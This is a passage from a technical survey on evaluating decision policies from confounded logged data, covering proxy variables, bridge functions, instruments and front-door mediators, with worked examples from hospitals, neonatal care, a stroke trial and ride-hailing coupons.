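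To train a network to make the correct update, Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching":

1. Draw a task and tell the expert, but not the model, what θ is.
2. Have the model predict the expert's next action, then draw its own action from that prediction and carry it out.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done at that point, and penalise the model for having given that action a low probability.
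4. Continue from the outcome of the model's own action.

Since the model's actions no longer carry information about θ during training, the model learns not to treat them as evidence. But the method needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. With only a log, training fails once the model's action differs from the recorded one, because the log doesn't show what would have happened next. Continuing from another recorded sequence that begins with the model's action may not work either, because that sequence may come from a task with a different θ. Ortega and colleagues leave this case open, and point out that even a log of every possible sequence would not be enough without assumptions about the hidden variable.

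## Recovering action values from noisy measurements of the hidden cause

Most of the sequential methods so far assume that the hidden variable is drawn afresh at every step, which rules out an undiagnosed illness that lasts for a patient's whole stay. But a lasting illness leaves traces in the records, such as an odd blood test or a nurse's worried note. These traces are proxies, which are recorded variables that carry noisy information about a hidden confounder. With two suitable proxies, an analyst can recover an exact interventional value from the log without choosing a Γ or knowing how accurate either proxy is.

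### Why one noisy measurement is not enough

In the drug example, half of the patients are severe cases, doctors treat 80% of those and 20% of the mild ones, and the true recovery rates are 0.70 with the drug and 0.60 without it. Suppose the log lacks severity but includes a triage nurse's flag, which marks 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. For every thousand patients, the log then looks like this:

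| | Got the drug | of whom recovered | Did not get it | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (500) | 370 | 189 | 130 | 68 |
| Not flagged (500) | 130 | 101 | 370 | 292 |

Using the nurse's flag in the adjustment formula as if it were severity removes only part of the confounding. The formula then gives 0.5 × 189/370 + 0.5 × 101/130 = 0.644 for the drug and 0.656 for no drug. The error is much smaller than in the raw comparison (0.58 against 0.72), but the drug still looks slightly harmful, even though the nurse is right nine times out of ten. Among the patients she did not flag, 31% of those who got the drug were severe cases, compared with 3% of those who did not, so the comparison within that group is still confounded.

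Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) review earlier work on this shortcut in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*. Adjusting for a two-valued proxy generally reduces the bias but does not remove it, and when the confounder has more than two levels, even reducing the bias seems to require further assumptions. A partial correction can still be useful. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested a method that uses one noisy proxy in simulated dosage, pricing and ad-targeting problems, and report 65% higher reward under confounding.

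### What a second measurement adds

Now suppose the hospital also took a blood sample before treatment but analysed it only afterwards. The result is abnormal for 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, so it is abnormal for 500 of the thousand patients. Among those who got the drug, it is abnormal for 290 of the 370 flagged patients and 50 of the 130 unflagged ones. The value of treating everyone follows in three steps:

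1. Compute the share of abnormal results in each group of treated patients: 78.4% among the flagged and 38.5% among the unflagged.
2. Find the mixture of the two groups in which 50% of results are abnormal, as in the whole population. It gives the flagged group a weight of 0.289 and the unflagged group 0.711.
3. Apply those weights to the groups' recovery rates: 0.289 × 0.511 + 0.711 × 0.777 = 0.70.

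For untreated patients, the same steps give weights of 0.711 and 0.289 and a recovery rate of 0.60. Both answers are correct.

The blood test indicates how many severe cases a mixture contains. The rate of abnormal results among severe patients is the same in every group, as is the rate among mild patients, so a mixture has the population's share of abnormal results only if it has the population's share of severe patients. The nurse's flag gives us two groups to mix, with different proportions of severe cases. Among patients with the same severity and treatment, recovery doesn't depend on the flag, so severe patients in the mixture recover at the same rate as severe patients in general.

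### The general formula

Miao and colleagues derive the result for a hidden state U with any finite number of levels. Let Z be the proxy that is unrelated to the reward once U and the action are known (the nurse's flag), and W the proxy that is unrelated to the action once U is known (the blood test). P(W|Z,a) is a matrix with one column for each value of Z, listing how often each value of W occurs among cases with that Z and action a. The other terms are matrices or vectors of the same kind. The assumptions imply two equations:

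P(W|Z,a) = P(W|U) P(U|Z,a)

E[Y|Z,a] = E[Y|U,a] P(U|Z,a)

The log gives both left-hand sides but nothing on the right. The derivation removes the unknown parts as follows:

1. Solve the first equation for P(U|Z,a), which is P(W|U)⁻¹ P(W|Z,a), and substitute it into the second.
2. Multiply by the inverse of P(W|Z,a). This gives E[Y|U,a] P(W|U)⁻¹ = E[Y|Z,a] P(W|Z,a)⁻¹.
3. Multiply both sides by P(W), which equals P(W|U) P(U). On the left, P(W|U) cancels and leaves E[Y|U,a] P(U), the interventional value.

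The result is

E[Y|do(a)] = E[Y|Z,a] P(W|Z,a)⁻¹ P(W)

and everything on the right can be computed from the log. The proxies' accuracies, P(W|U), cancel out. An earlier method by Kuroki and Pearl had to recover those accuracies first, which requires stronger conditions.

In plain words, the formula needs the following:

- Once the hidden state is known, W is unrelated to the action and to Z. In the example, doctors did not act on the blood result, and the nurse and the laboratory make unrelated errors.
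- Once the hidden state and the action are known, Z is unrelated to the reward.
- Each proxy has at least as many values as the hidden state has levels, and both respond to every difference between those levels. Otherwise the matrix has no inverse.

*ProximalFM* (2026), which estimates how treatment effects vary between patients, allows Z to be directly related to the treatment decision and W to affect the outcome directly. Doctors can therefore read the nurse's flag and respond to it.

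If a proxy has too few values, the size of the action's effect is generally not identified, but Miao and colleagues show that the log can sometimes still be used to test whether there is an effect. Their test checks whether differences in W between groups fully account for the differences in reward. If they do not, the action must have some effect.

### Weak proxies

Inverting a nearly singular matrix magnifies errors, just as dividing by a small number does. In the two-valued case, the divisor is the difference in the share of abnormal blood results between flagged and unflagged patients who received the same treatment. If both proxies are right only 60% of the time, this difference shrinks from 0.40 to 0.026.

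| | Flag 90% accurate, blood test 80% | Both 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in abnormal results, treated patients | 0.40 | 0.026 |
| Weights on flagged and unflagged | 0.29 and 0.71 | −1.75 and 2.75 |
| Estimate from an unlimited log | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Approximate standard error, 1,000 patients | 0.03 | 0.23 |

With the weak proxies, 160 of the 280 flagged patients who got the drug should have abnormal results. Chance could easily lower that count to 152, which is about one standard deviation below 160. With the other figures unchanged, the estimated recovery rate would then be −30%. The hospital would need about 60 times as many patients to match the precision of the stronger pair of proxies.

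### Past and present observations as proxies

A hospital stay produces repeated measurements of the same patient, which may serve as proxies for one another. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019) use this idea in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, treating each observation in a partially observable Markov decision process as a noisy measurement of the hidden state. The behaviour policy chooses actions using the hidden state, while the target policy can use only the recorded history. The previous observation serves as Z and the current one as W.

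When there are several decisions, the matrix formula above for one decision extends to a sum over every possible sequence of observations and actions. For each sequence, the probability that the target policy would choose its actions is multiplied by a chain of matrices, one per step. Each matrix contains an inverse, P(Z_t|a_t, Z_t−1)⁻¹, where Z_t is now the observation at step t. The sum of these products is the target policy's expected reward at step t. The log must also include one observation from before the first decision.

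The inverse exists only if the previous observation helps predict the current one. Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that the method therefore fails if each hidden state is drawn independently. The method complements robust fitted Q-evaluation and Causal-DQN, which require independent draws.

The doctors must also respond to the hidden state and not to errors in the recorded reading. This assumption fits hospitals poorly because doctors read the same monitor that feeds the log. A faulty reading would then affect their treatment directly, and the current observation would no longer qualify as W. Tennenholtz and colleagues' second model, which they call decoupled, avoids this problem. It separates recorded variables that doctors can act on, such as blood pressure, from independent readings of the hidden part, such as the tone of a doctor's notes. The matrices then need only as many rows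 and columns as the hidden part has levels.

The researchers tested the decoupled version on simulated patients. The hidden variables were the doctor's mood and how well the patient looked to her, and the log had ten million patient histories of four steps each. In a typical environment, the error of ordinary importance sampling grew with the strength of confounding until it ranked the target policy above the doctors' policy, even though the target policy was worse. The proxy estimate stayed accurate at every strength tested. The researchers also searched for less favourable cases. In one, the estimates became erratic under strong confounding because the matrices were almost impossible to invert. In another, importance sampling had no bias despite the confounding, so using the proxies had no advantage.

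Ten million histories is a very large log for four decisions. The AI Clinician has 750 recorded states and 25 actions, so the original version would need 25 matrices of 750 by 750 for each time step. That is about 14 million probabilities to estimate, from training data with 17,083 admissions.

### Bridge functions

For large or continuous measurements, researchers replace the matrices with bridge functions. A value bridge h(W,a) gives each case a score based on its W, such that the scores average to the correct expected reward within each level of the hidden state:

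E[h(W,a) | U,a] = E[Y | U,a]

In the drug example, the bridge for treated patients gives a score of 0.367 for an abnormal blood result and 1.033 for a normal one. Severe patients have abnormal results 80% of the time, so their average score is 0.8 × 0.367 + 0.2 × 1.033 = 0.50, which is their true recovery rate on the drug. The average score for mild patients is 0.90, which is also their true recovery rate. The individual scores are not recovery rates, since one of them is greater than 1. The average score over all thousand patients, half of whom have abnormal results, is 0.70.

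Severity is hidden, so nobody can solve this equation directly. The log supplies a version with Z in place of U:

E[h(W,a) | Z,a] = E[Y | Z,a]

The flagged patients who got the drug include 290 with abnormal results and 80 with normal ones. Their scores add up to 290 × 0.367 + 80 × 1.033 = 189, the number who recovered. The unflagged patients' scores add up to 101, which also matches the number who recovered in that group. With two groups and two unknown scores, the log determines the bridge. For continuous variables, the same condition becomes an integral equation with an unknown function. This equation may have several solutions, but Miao and colleagues prove that they all give the correct interventional value if Z is informative enough about U.

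A weight bridge q(Z,a) does for inverse propensity weighting what h does for action values:

E[q(Z,a) | U,a] = 1 / P(a|U)

If severity were recorded, treated patients would have a weight of 1.25 if severe and 5 if mild. The weight bridge assigns 0.78 to flagged patients and 5.47 to unflagged ones, which averages to 1.25 among severe patients and 5 among mild ones. The weighted recoveries are 189 × 0.78 + 101 × 5.47 = 700 per thousand, which is again correct.

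In *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021) distinguish true bridges, which solve the equations involving the hidden state, from learnable bridges, which solve versions of those equations that use only logged data. Every true bridge is learnable, but a learnable bridge may not be true. They prove that any learnable value bridge gives the correct policy value if a true weight bridge exists, and that any learnable weight bridge does so if a true value bridge exists. The analyst therefore has to assume that a true bridge exists, but doesn't have to find it.

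The basic proxy formula averages over W, so it recovers only the average effect of an action and cannot produce a policy that depends on the context. Shi and colleagues, however, evaluate policies that respond to the current observation by putting the policy's choices inside the bridge equation. The claim in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) that proxy methods in general have this limitation is therefore too strong.

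### Learning a bridge for a sequence

Write o⁻ for the previous observation, o for the current one and o′ for the next. In a process that continues indefinitely, Shi and colleagues' value bridge b solves

E[ b(a,o) | a,o⁻ ] = E[ π(a|o) ( R + γ Σ_a′ b(a′,o′) ) | a,o⁻ ]

where π is the target policy. This resembles the Bellman equation, except that both sides are averages over cases with the same action and previous observation. The policy's value is Σ_a b(a,o), averaged over starting observations.

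Fitted Q-evaluation cannot solve this equation, because it predicts the targets from the current observation, and that regression is biased when the observation is only a noisy reading of the state. Shi and colleagues use minimax learning, in which two models work against each other:

1. Start with a candidate bridge, and compute an error for every logged step: π(a|o)(R + γ Σ_a′ b(a′,o′)) − b(a,o).
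2. Train a second model, the critic, to find a pattern in these errors that depends on the action and previous observation. For a correct bridge, the errors average to zero for every such combination.
3. Adjust the bridge to weaken the strongest pattern the critic can find, and repeat.

The bridge can be a neural network. The researchers recommend a simpler type of model for the critic, one for which the best pattern has an exact formula. They also combine the value and weight bridges into an estimate that is correct if either bridge is correct.

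A small example shows how large the naive error can be. The state, observation and action each have two values, and the log has 10,000 histories of 100 steps each. The behaviour policy has a fixed probability of picking the action that matches the hidden state, and the target policy picks actions at random.

| Action matches hidden state | True value | Bridge estimate | Observation treated as the state |
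|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 4.94 | 5.01 | 7.0 |
| 50% (no confounding) | 4.99 | 5.008 | 5.004 |
| 25% | 5.03 | 5.07 | 3.008 |

When a hidden context influenced the logged actions, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses proxies only to correct the reward term in the Bellman equation.

### Which policies the proxies allow

*Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) treats a sequence with a fixed number of decisions as a series of nested one-step proxy problems. At each step, the weight bridges from earlier steps correct the history so that it looks as if the target policy had made all the earlier decisions. The method therefore fits the weight bridges from the first step to the last, then the value bridges from the last step back to the first, so an error in one fit carries over into the later ones.

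The choice of proxies restricts the policies that the method can evaluate, since a target policy that uses Z would break the independence that Z needs. Bennett and Kallus describe three options:

| Action-side proxy Z | Reward-side proxy W | What the target policy may use |
|---|---|---|
| Previous observation | Current observation | Current observation only |
| Observation from k steps ago | Current observation | The k most recent steps |
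| One of two separate current readings | The other reading | Everything except the readings reserved for Z |

An older observation allows a more flexible policy but is usually a weaker proxy. The last option is attractive when the log includes a test that will not be available after deployment, because the policy loses no usable input if that test serves as Z.

In a simulation with three hidden states, three decisions and an observation that was correct 80% of the time, the proxy estimates approached the true values as the log grew from 200 to 10,000 histories. A model that treated observations as states stayed biased for two of the three target policies. The proxy estimates varied more from run to run, and Bennett and Kallus acknowledge that their variance is often high with about a thousand histories, even in this toy problem. A version of Tennenholtz and colleagues' formula did very poorly.

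### A sepsis simulation with hidden diabetes

Bennett and Kallus's larger test uses a sepsis simulator by Oberst and Sontag, with three steps and the same kinds of measurements and treatments as in Namkoong and colleagues' simulation. The reward at each step is 1 if all measurements are safe without treatment and falls as low as −10 if three or more are unsafe. A random 25% of patients are always logged as "not diabetic", whether or not they have diabetes.

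The simulated doctors knew each patient's true state and followed the best policy 90% of the time, choosing at random the other 10%. The researchers learned the target policy from a log of 10,000 patients, treating the incomplete records as the full state. They then drew 50 new logs of 10,000 patients each and evaluated the policy on every log. Their proxies were the previous and current diabetes information, each combined with the patient's other current measurements.

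The bridge method's results depend heavily on its many settings. In practice, the true values would be unknown and couldn't guide the choice of settings, so the researchers also tried an automatic rule. It runs all 81 combinations of settings, discards estimates outside the range of observed rewards, and takes the median of the rest.

| | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error | Correctly ranks the target policy below the doctors |
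|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges, best settings in hindsight | −2.370 | 0.597 | 0.599 | 82% |
| Bridges, automatic rule | −2.459 | 0.182 | 0.258 | 100% |
| Incomplete records treated as the state | −1.261 | 0.054 | 1.015 | 0% |

The target policy's true value is −2.275, which is worse than the doctors' −1.799. The naive evaluation still ranked the target policy above the doctors' in all 50 runs, while the bridge method with the automatic rule always ranked it below. An evaluation needs to catch this kind of mistake, because the naive method would rate a policy highly for the same reason that it produced the policy.

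However, the simulation seems to break the method's assumption that bridges exist. A diabetic patient whose status is hidden has the same current record as a non-diabetic patient with the same measurements. If diabetes affects their prospects, no score based on that record can average to the correct value for both. The simulation also fails Bennett and Kallus's sufficient condition for bridges to exist, which requires at least as many observations as hidden states, because it has 2,880 hidden states and only 1,440 possible observations. This may explain some of the remaining bias. The good results suggest that the method can still work when its assumptions are somewhat violated, but the proof does not cover that case.

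### Can anyone check the proxy conditions?

One objection is that the method replaces one untestable assumption with others. An analyst who doubts that the log includes every confounder must instead assume that two proxies satisfy certain independence conditions given an unrecorded variable.

Miao and colleagues reply that one can partly check this by computing the matrix P(W|Z,a) from the log and testing whether it has an inverse. But this test does not show how many levels the hidden state has. If severity had three levels and each proxy only two values, the two-by-two matrix could still have an inverse, and the formula would generally give a wrong answer with no sign of the error. The log also provides little evidence about whether the independence conditions hold.

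The check is still useful because weak proxies make violations more harmful. Suppose staff watch flagged patients more closely, which raises their recovery rate by five percentage points with or without the drug. Z then affects the reward directly, which violates an assumption of the method. Half the patients are flagged, so the true values rise to 0.725 with the drug and 0.625 without it.

| | Estimate with the drug | Estimate without it |
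|---|---|---|
| Flag 90% accurate, blood test 80% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Both 60% accurate | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The estimate from the stronger pair is off by about one percentage point, while the estimate from the weaker pair reverses the ranking. A larger log would not help. An analyst can tell from the matrix which case applies.

Knowledge of how the hospital works can support some of the independence conditions. If the laboratory analysed a blood sample after the doctor chose the treatment, the result cannot have influenced that choice. This claim is more specific than "nothing relevant is missing from the log", and someone familiar with the hospital can confirm or dispute it. However, the doctor may still have noticed something else that the blood test also picks up.

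Other researchers try to make the method less dependent on choosing the right proxies. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) selects proxies from the data and allows for several hidden confounders and for proxies that affect the outcome. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) does not require assigning the roles of Z and W in advance or solving an inverse problem. It recovered the known effect in simulations with proxies ranging from single numbers to images. Both approaches still depend on assumptions about how the hidden variable relates to the recorded ones, so they only partly answer the objection.

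*Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (2025) starts from many candidate proxies, some of which may violate the conditions. Under a linear model, it selects the valid proxies and estimates the effect together, using a median and a regression penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. A median can ignore badly wrong values if most of the others are right, so the method needs most of the proxies to be valid, but not all. The paper applies the method to real intensive-care records from the SUPPORT study to estimate the effect on 30-day survival of right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart to measure pressures. This application involves a single decision, and Bennett and Kallus leave applying their own method to real sequences of decisions to future work.

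## Neonatal care and ride-hailing: values recovered through an instrument or a mediator

Proxies help because they carry information about the hidden confounder, but two other kinds of recorded variable, instruments and mediators, can help without doing so. An instrument changes which action people take but has no other connection with the outcome. A mediator is a step between the action and its reward.

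The first setting is the care of premature babies. High-level neonatal intensive care units have more advanced equipment and more patients than other units. If mothers with riskier pregnancies tend to choose hospitals with high-level units, comparing survival rates will understate the benefit of these units. Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating and Improving Dynamic Treatment Regimes With a Time-Varying Instrumental Variable*, use travel time as an instrument. They take the difference between each mother's travel times to the nearest high-level unit and the nearest low-level one.

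### Why travel time may serve as an instrument

Travel time has to meet three conditions:

- It influences where mothers deliver.
- It affects the baby only through the choice of hospital.
- It is unrelated to hidden risks, once the analyst has adjusted for recorded characteristics such as the mother's demographics and neighbourhood.

We can confirm the first condition from the log, but not the other two. A long drive during labour might harm the baby directly. High-level units may be concentrated in cities, where antenatal care and air quality differ in ways that the neighbourhood data only partly capture. A mother who expects a difficult pregnancy might also move closer to a good hospital, which would make travel time correlate with the hidden risk.

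### Bounds from an instrument

Suppose half of all pregnancies are high-risk, the log doesn't record which, and the proportion is the same near high-level units as far from them. Delivering at a high-level unit raises the chance of a healthy baby from 60% to 70% for high-risk pregnancies and from 80% to 90% for the others. Of the mothers living near one, 90% of the high-risk group and 50% of the low-risk group deliver there. Of those living far away, 70% and 10% do. The log then looks like this:

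| | High-level unit | of which healthy | Low-level unit | of which healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near (1,000) | 700 | 540 | 300 | 230 |
| Far (1,000) | 400 | 290 | 600 | 450 |

If we ignore distance, 75.5% of babies at high-level units are healthy, compared with 75.6% at low-level ones, so the level of the unit appears to make no difference.

To use the instrument, an analyst can compute the causal bounds for one decision separately for the near and far groups. Both groups have the same mix of risks and distance has no effect of its own, so sending everyone to a high-level unit would have the same average result in each group. The true value must therefore lie where the two intervals overlap.

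| | Bounds, near | Bounds, far | Overlap | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at a high-level unit | 0.54–0.84 | 0.29–0.89 | 0.54–0.84 | 0.80 |
| Everyone at a low-level unit | 0.23–0.93 | 0.45–0.85 | 0.45–0.85 | 0.70 |

Without the instrument, the intervals would be 0.42–0.87 and 0.34–0.89. Narrowing them is useful but doesn't show which unit is better, though a stronger instrument could. In the earlier example of two hospitals that favoured different drugs, the hospital was in effect an instrument, and using it was enough to rule out a drug.

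The table also suggests hidden confounding. At high-level units, 77% of babies whose mothers live nearby are healthy, compared with 72.5% of those whose mothers live far away. If distance is a valid instrument and there is no hidden confounding, these figures should differ only by sampling error.

Chen and Zhang use bounds that still hold under a weaker condition, that mothers living near a large hospital may do better than distant ones at the same kind of unit, but not worse. This allows for some of the advantages of living nearby. In the example, the bounds become 0.42–0.84 for high-level units and 0.45–0.89 for low-level ones, so most of the gain from the instrument disappears.

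### When an instrument gives a single value

Suppose a high-level unit adds the same amount β to every baby's chance of being healthy. The average outcome in each distance group is then β times the share of mothers who use a high-level unit, plus a term for the hidden risks, which is the same in both groups. Subtracting one group from the other removes that term:

β = (E[Y|near] − E[Y|far]) / (P(high-level|near) − P(high-level|far))

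In the example, 77% of all nearby mothers and 74% of distant ones have healthy babies, so β = 0.03/0.30 = 0.10, which is correct.

Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but high-level units raise the chance from 60% to 80% for high-risk pregnancies and leave it at 80% for the others. The average benefit is still 0.10, but the formula gives 0.02/0.30 = 0.067. This estimate is the average benefit among mothers whose choice depends on distance, and two-thirds of them are low-risk and gain nothing. The formula would again give 0.10 if distance changed the choices of both risk groups equally. Recovering a single value for the whole population therefore requires an assumption that limits how the effect, or the response to the instrument, varies with the hidden cause.

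Levis, Bonvini and colleagues, in *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables*, describe the assumptions needed to identify a single average effect from an instrument as strong and untestable. Kilbertus, Kusner and Silva write in *A Class of Algorithms for General Instrumental Variable Models* that machine learning methods for instruments generally need a condition such as additive errors, where the hidden cause shifts the outcome by the same amount whatever the action.

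A weak instrument magnifies errors, as weak proxies do. If living nearby directly raised the share of healthy babies by one percentage point, the first estimate would rise from 0.10 to 0.13. If distance changed the choice of hospital by only 3 percentage points instead of 30, the same direct effect would raise the estimate to 0.43.

### Two deliveries, two decisions

In an earlier study, Lorch and colleagues (2012) used travel time to study babies born between 23 and 37 weeks, and found that they did significantly better at hospitals with high-level units. These units have limited capacity, so Chen and Zhang ask which mothers should have priority. Other research suggests that the units save many very premature babies but make little difference at around 37 weeks.

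Chen and Zhang's design follows mothers through two deliveries, and the action each time is the choice of unit. The mothers moved house between deliveries, so each decision has its own travel time. *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes the data as about 180,000 records of such mothers in Pennsylvania between 1995 and 2009. Chen and Zhang compare this setup to a two-stage randomised trial in which participants don't always follow their assignment.

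Their method works backwards:

1. For the second delivery, compute the lowest and highest expected reward of each action, given the mother's recorded history.
2. Combine the two into one score, λ × lowest + (1 − λ) × highest, and choose the action with the higher score. The analyst sets λ between 0 and 1.
3. Add the score of that choice to the reward from the first delivery, and use the sum as the outcome when computing bounds for the first decision.
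4. Choose the first action in the same way, then simplify the whole rule if necessary, for example to a small decision tree.

The recommendation can depend on λ. With the overlapping intervals in the example, a pessimist (λ = 1) prefers the high-level unit, 0.54 to 0.45, while an optimist (λ = 0) prefers the low-level one, 0.85 to 0.84. Setting λ = 0.5 minimises the worst-case loss from a wrong choice, and the high-level unit then has the higher value, 0.69 to 0.65.

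A second version of the method starts from an existing rule and departs from it only when the bounds show that another action is better. Chen and Zhang point out that the sensitivity analysis Kallus and Zhou used for hormone therapy always allows for the possibility of no hidden confounding, however large Γ is, so it can never improve on the policy that would be best in that case. An instrument can rule out that possibility and justify a different policy.

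In Chen and Zhang's simulations, both versions did better than methods that assume no hidden confounding. From the neonatal records, they estimated rules that assign mothers to high-level or low-level units according to their recorded characteristics, and describe these rules as useful. The evidence is weaker than a trial's because no one assigned mothers by these rules. The rules also depend on both the instrument and the chosen λ, and mothers who move between two births may differ from other mothers.

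### The International Stroke Trial

Random assignment can also serve as an instrument in trials where some patients don't take the treatment assigned to them. The assignment is unrelated to hidden causes, but those causes may influence which treatment a patient takes. Zhang and Bareinboim (2020) derive bounds for this case in *Bounding Causal Effects on Continuous Outcome*, for outcomes between 0 and 1. They sort patients into types by the treatment each would take under every possible assignment. With two assignments and two treatments, there are four types: those who always take the drug, those who never do, those who comply, and those who do the opposite. A linear program then finds the smallest and largest average outcomes that any mix of types consistent with the logged data could produce.

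The researchers gave these bounds to bandit algorithms, which used them as caps, as B-kl-UCB does. They tested the algorithms with records from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned 19,435 patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. The patients' age, sex and level of consciousness came from the trial, but the researchers calculated the outcome from an invented formula in which aspirin helps everyone except older men. They created the confounding by keeping only the records that matched certain treatment rules and then hiding patient characteristics that the rules used. Four rules served as the four values of the instrument.

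The true average scores were 0.695 with aspirin and 0.620 without it. The bounds were 0.484–0.753 with aspirin and 0.591–0.651 without it. The first interval contains the second, so the bounds alone cannot show that aspirin is better. But the upper bound without aspirin, 0.651, is below the true average with aspirin, so an agent that can experiment soon stops withholding aspirin.

| Task | No log | Bounds from about 9,700 records | Bounds from 100–300 records | Log treated as own experience |
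|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, aspirin or not | 38.6 | 0.07 | 37.9 | 373.4 |
| Trials needed to identify the better treatment | 6,500 | 4,400 | 6,500 | 8,200 |
| Regret, two policies based on sex | 111.8 | 0.07 | 110.8 | 153.9 |
| Regret, six policies based on sex and consciousness | 230.5 | 44.4 | 187.1 | 318.2 |

The regrets are averages over 100 simulations of 5,000 trials each. In the first row, each patient who goes without aspirin adds about 0.075 to the regret, so the naive agent, with a regret of 373, withheld aspirin almost every time. The agent with good bounds withheld it about once. In the last row, the caps were low enough to help against only three of the five inferior policies, so the advantage was smaller.

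The researchers built the instrument themselves, so it was certain to be valid. The experiment therefore shows how much correct bounds can help, but it provides no evidence about aspirin or about how often real instruments satisfy the conditions.

### Planning with an instrument

For longer sequences, Liao and colleagues use an instrument to learn how the environment changes, then plan with the result. They assume that the next state is

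s′ = F(s,a) + e

where e is a hidden disturbance that also influenced the logged action. An ordinary regression of s′ on s and a is therefore biased. The instrument z is unrelated to e, whose average is zero, so averaging both sides for a given value of z removes the disturbance:

E[s′ | z] = E[F(s,a) | z]

The method uses minimax learning, as for bridge functions, to find an F that satisfies this equation for every z. Value iteration then uses F to find the best policy by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation with the best action at each step. The method can use travel time in minutes, whereas Chen and Zhang's bounds need a two-valued version, such as near or far.

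Getting a single answer requires assuming that the disturbance is additive, meaning that it shifts the next state by the same amount whatever the doctor does. This excludes undiagnosed heart failure that changes how a patient responds to fluids. But if a hidden variable is constant and always adds the same amount, subtracting each state from the next cancels it. This is one of the few ways to deal with a lasting confounder, though it works only when the confounder's effect is this simple.

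Liao and colleagues prove how much data is enough to learn a nearly optimal policy. The amount grows with the fourth power of the number of steps and falls with the fourth power of the instrument's strength, so the guarantee requires 16 times as much data if the instrument is half as strong. They believe this is the first such result for offline reinforcement learning with an instrument. The survey *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (2022) describes methods that use instrumental variables to improve estimates of action values in off-policy evaluation.

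### Coupons on a ride-hailing platform

An instrument comes before the action, and a mediator comes after it. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses a mediator to evaluate discounts on a ride-hailing platform. When a customer enters a destination, the platform decides whether to offer a discount. An automated policy makes most of these decisions, but staff intervene when a storm or a concert creates more demand than the drivers can meet. The log does not record these events, which also affect whether people order a ride.

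The log does record the final discount on each ride. This can differ from the coupon because the platform runs other promotions as well. The method needs three conditions, all within a given recorded state:

- The coupon affects customers only through the final discount.
- No hidden cause influences both the coupon and the final discount.
- Once the coupon decision is known, no hidden cause influences both the final discount and the customer's behaviour.

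### Deriving the front-door formula

Under these conditions, the coupon's effect can be recovered from the log in two parts. Here A is the coupon decision, M is the final discount and Y is the reward.

1. Nothing hidden connects the coupon with the discount, so setting the coupon has the same effect on the discount as observing it: P(m|do(a)) = P(m|a).
2. Among customers with the same coupon decision, the discount is unrelated to the hidden events. Averaging over the coupon decisions in their usual proportions therefore gives the discount's effect: E[Y|do(m)] = Σ_a′ P(a′) E[Y|m,a′].
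3. The coupon works only through the discount, so the two parts combine.

The result is Judea Pearl's front-door formula:

E[Y|do(a)] = Σ_m P(m|a) Σ_a′ P(a′) E[Y|m,a′]

Suppose half of all customers open the app at busy times and half at quiet times, which the log doesn't distinguish. The platform gives coupons to 80% of customers at quiet times and 20% at busy ones. With a coupon, 90% of customers end up with a discount, and without one 10% do. A discount raises the chance of an order from 40% to 60% at quiet times and from 70% to 90% at busy ones. For every thousand customers, the log shows:

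| | Discount | of whom ordered | No discount | of whom ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon (500) | 450 | 297 (66%) | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| No coupon (500) | 50 | 42 (84%) | 450 | 288 (64%) |

Overall, 64% of customers with a coupon ordered a ride and 66% of those without one did, so the coupon looks slightly harmful. The second step of the derivation gives an order rate of 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.75 if everyone had a discount, and 0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.55 if no one did. The value of the coupon is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.73, and the value of no coupon is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.57. Both values are correct, so the coupon raises the order rate by 16 percentage points.

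The calculation relies on the 100 customers whose discount didn't match their coupon. If every coupon led to a discount and nothing else did, two cells of the table would be empty and we could not use the formula.

### From one ride to many

A discount may also persuade a customer to use the app more often, so Shi and colleagues extend the formula to sequences. They add the mediator to the action value, which becomes Q(m,a,s), and adapt fitted Q-evaluation. In the regression targets, the value of the next state is now

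V(s) = Σ_m P_π(m|s) Σ_a P(a|s) Q(m,a,s)

where P_π(m|s) is how often the mediator would take the value m if the target policy chose the action, and P(a|s) is how often the logged policy chose a. This is the front-door formula applied at every step. The target policy determines the mediator, while the logged action remains in the formula only because it carries information about the hidden events.

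A second estimator weights each logged reward by the probability of the recorded mediator under the target policy, divided by its probability under the logged action. In the example, if the target policy gives everyone a coupon, customers who had one get weight 1. Those without a coupon get weight 0.9/0.1 = 9 if they received a discount and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 if they did not. The weighted orders total 320 + 42 × 9 + 288 × 0.11 = 730 per thousand, as before. For sequences, a further weight adjusts for how often the target policy would visit each state.

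Shi and colleagues combine the two estimators. If the model of the mediator is correct, the combined estimator converges to the true value when either the state-visit weights are correct or the action values and the model of the logged policy are both correct. They also provide a confidence interval.

The proof assumes that the hidden variables depend only on the current recorded state. This is more plausible in ride-hailing than in intensive care, because a hidden cause such as a storm will usually be over by the time a customer next opens the app.

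### Simulation and platform results

In a simulation with 100 decisions per customer, a standard estimator that assumes no hidden confounding stayed biased even as the number of customers in the log grew. The new estimator's error shrank towards zero, even when the researchers deliberately made one of the two sets of models inaccurate. A second simulation compared the new estimator with three standard methods. The researchers ran each standard method with and without the mediator as an extra state variable, and adding it did not remove the bias. The new estimator had the smallest errors, and its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

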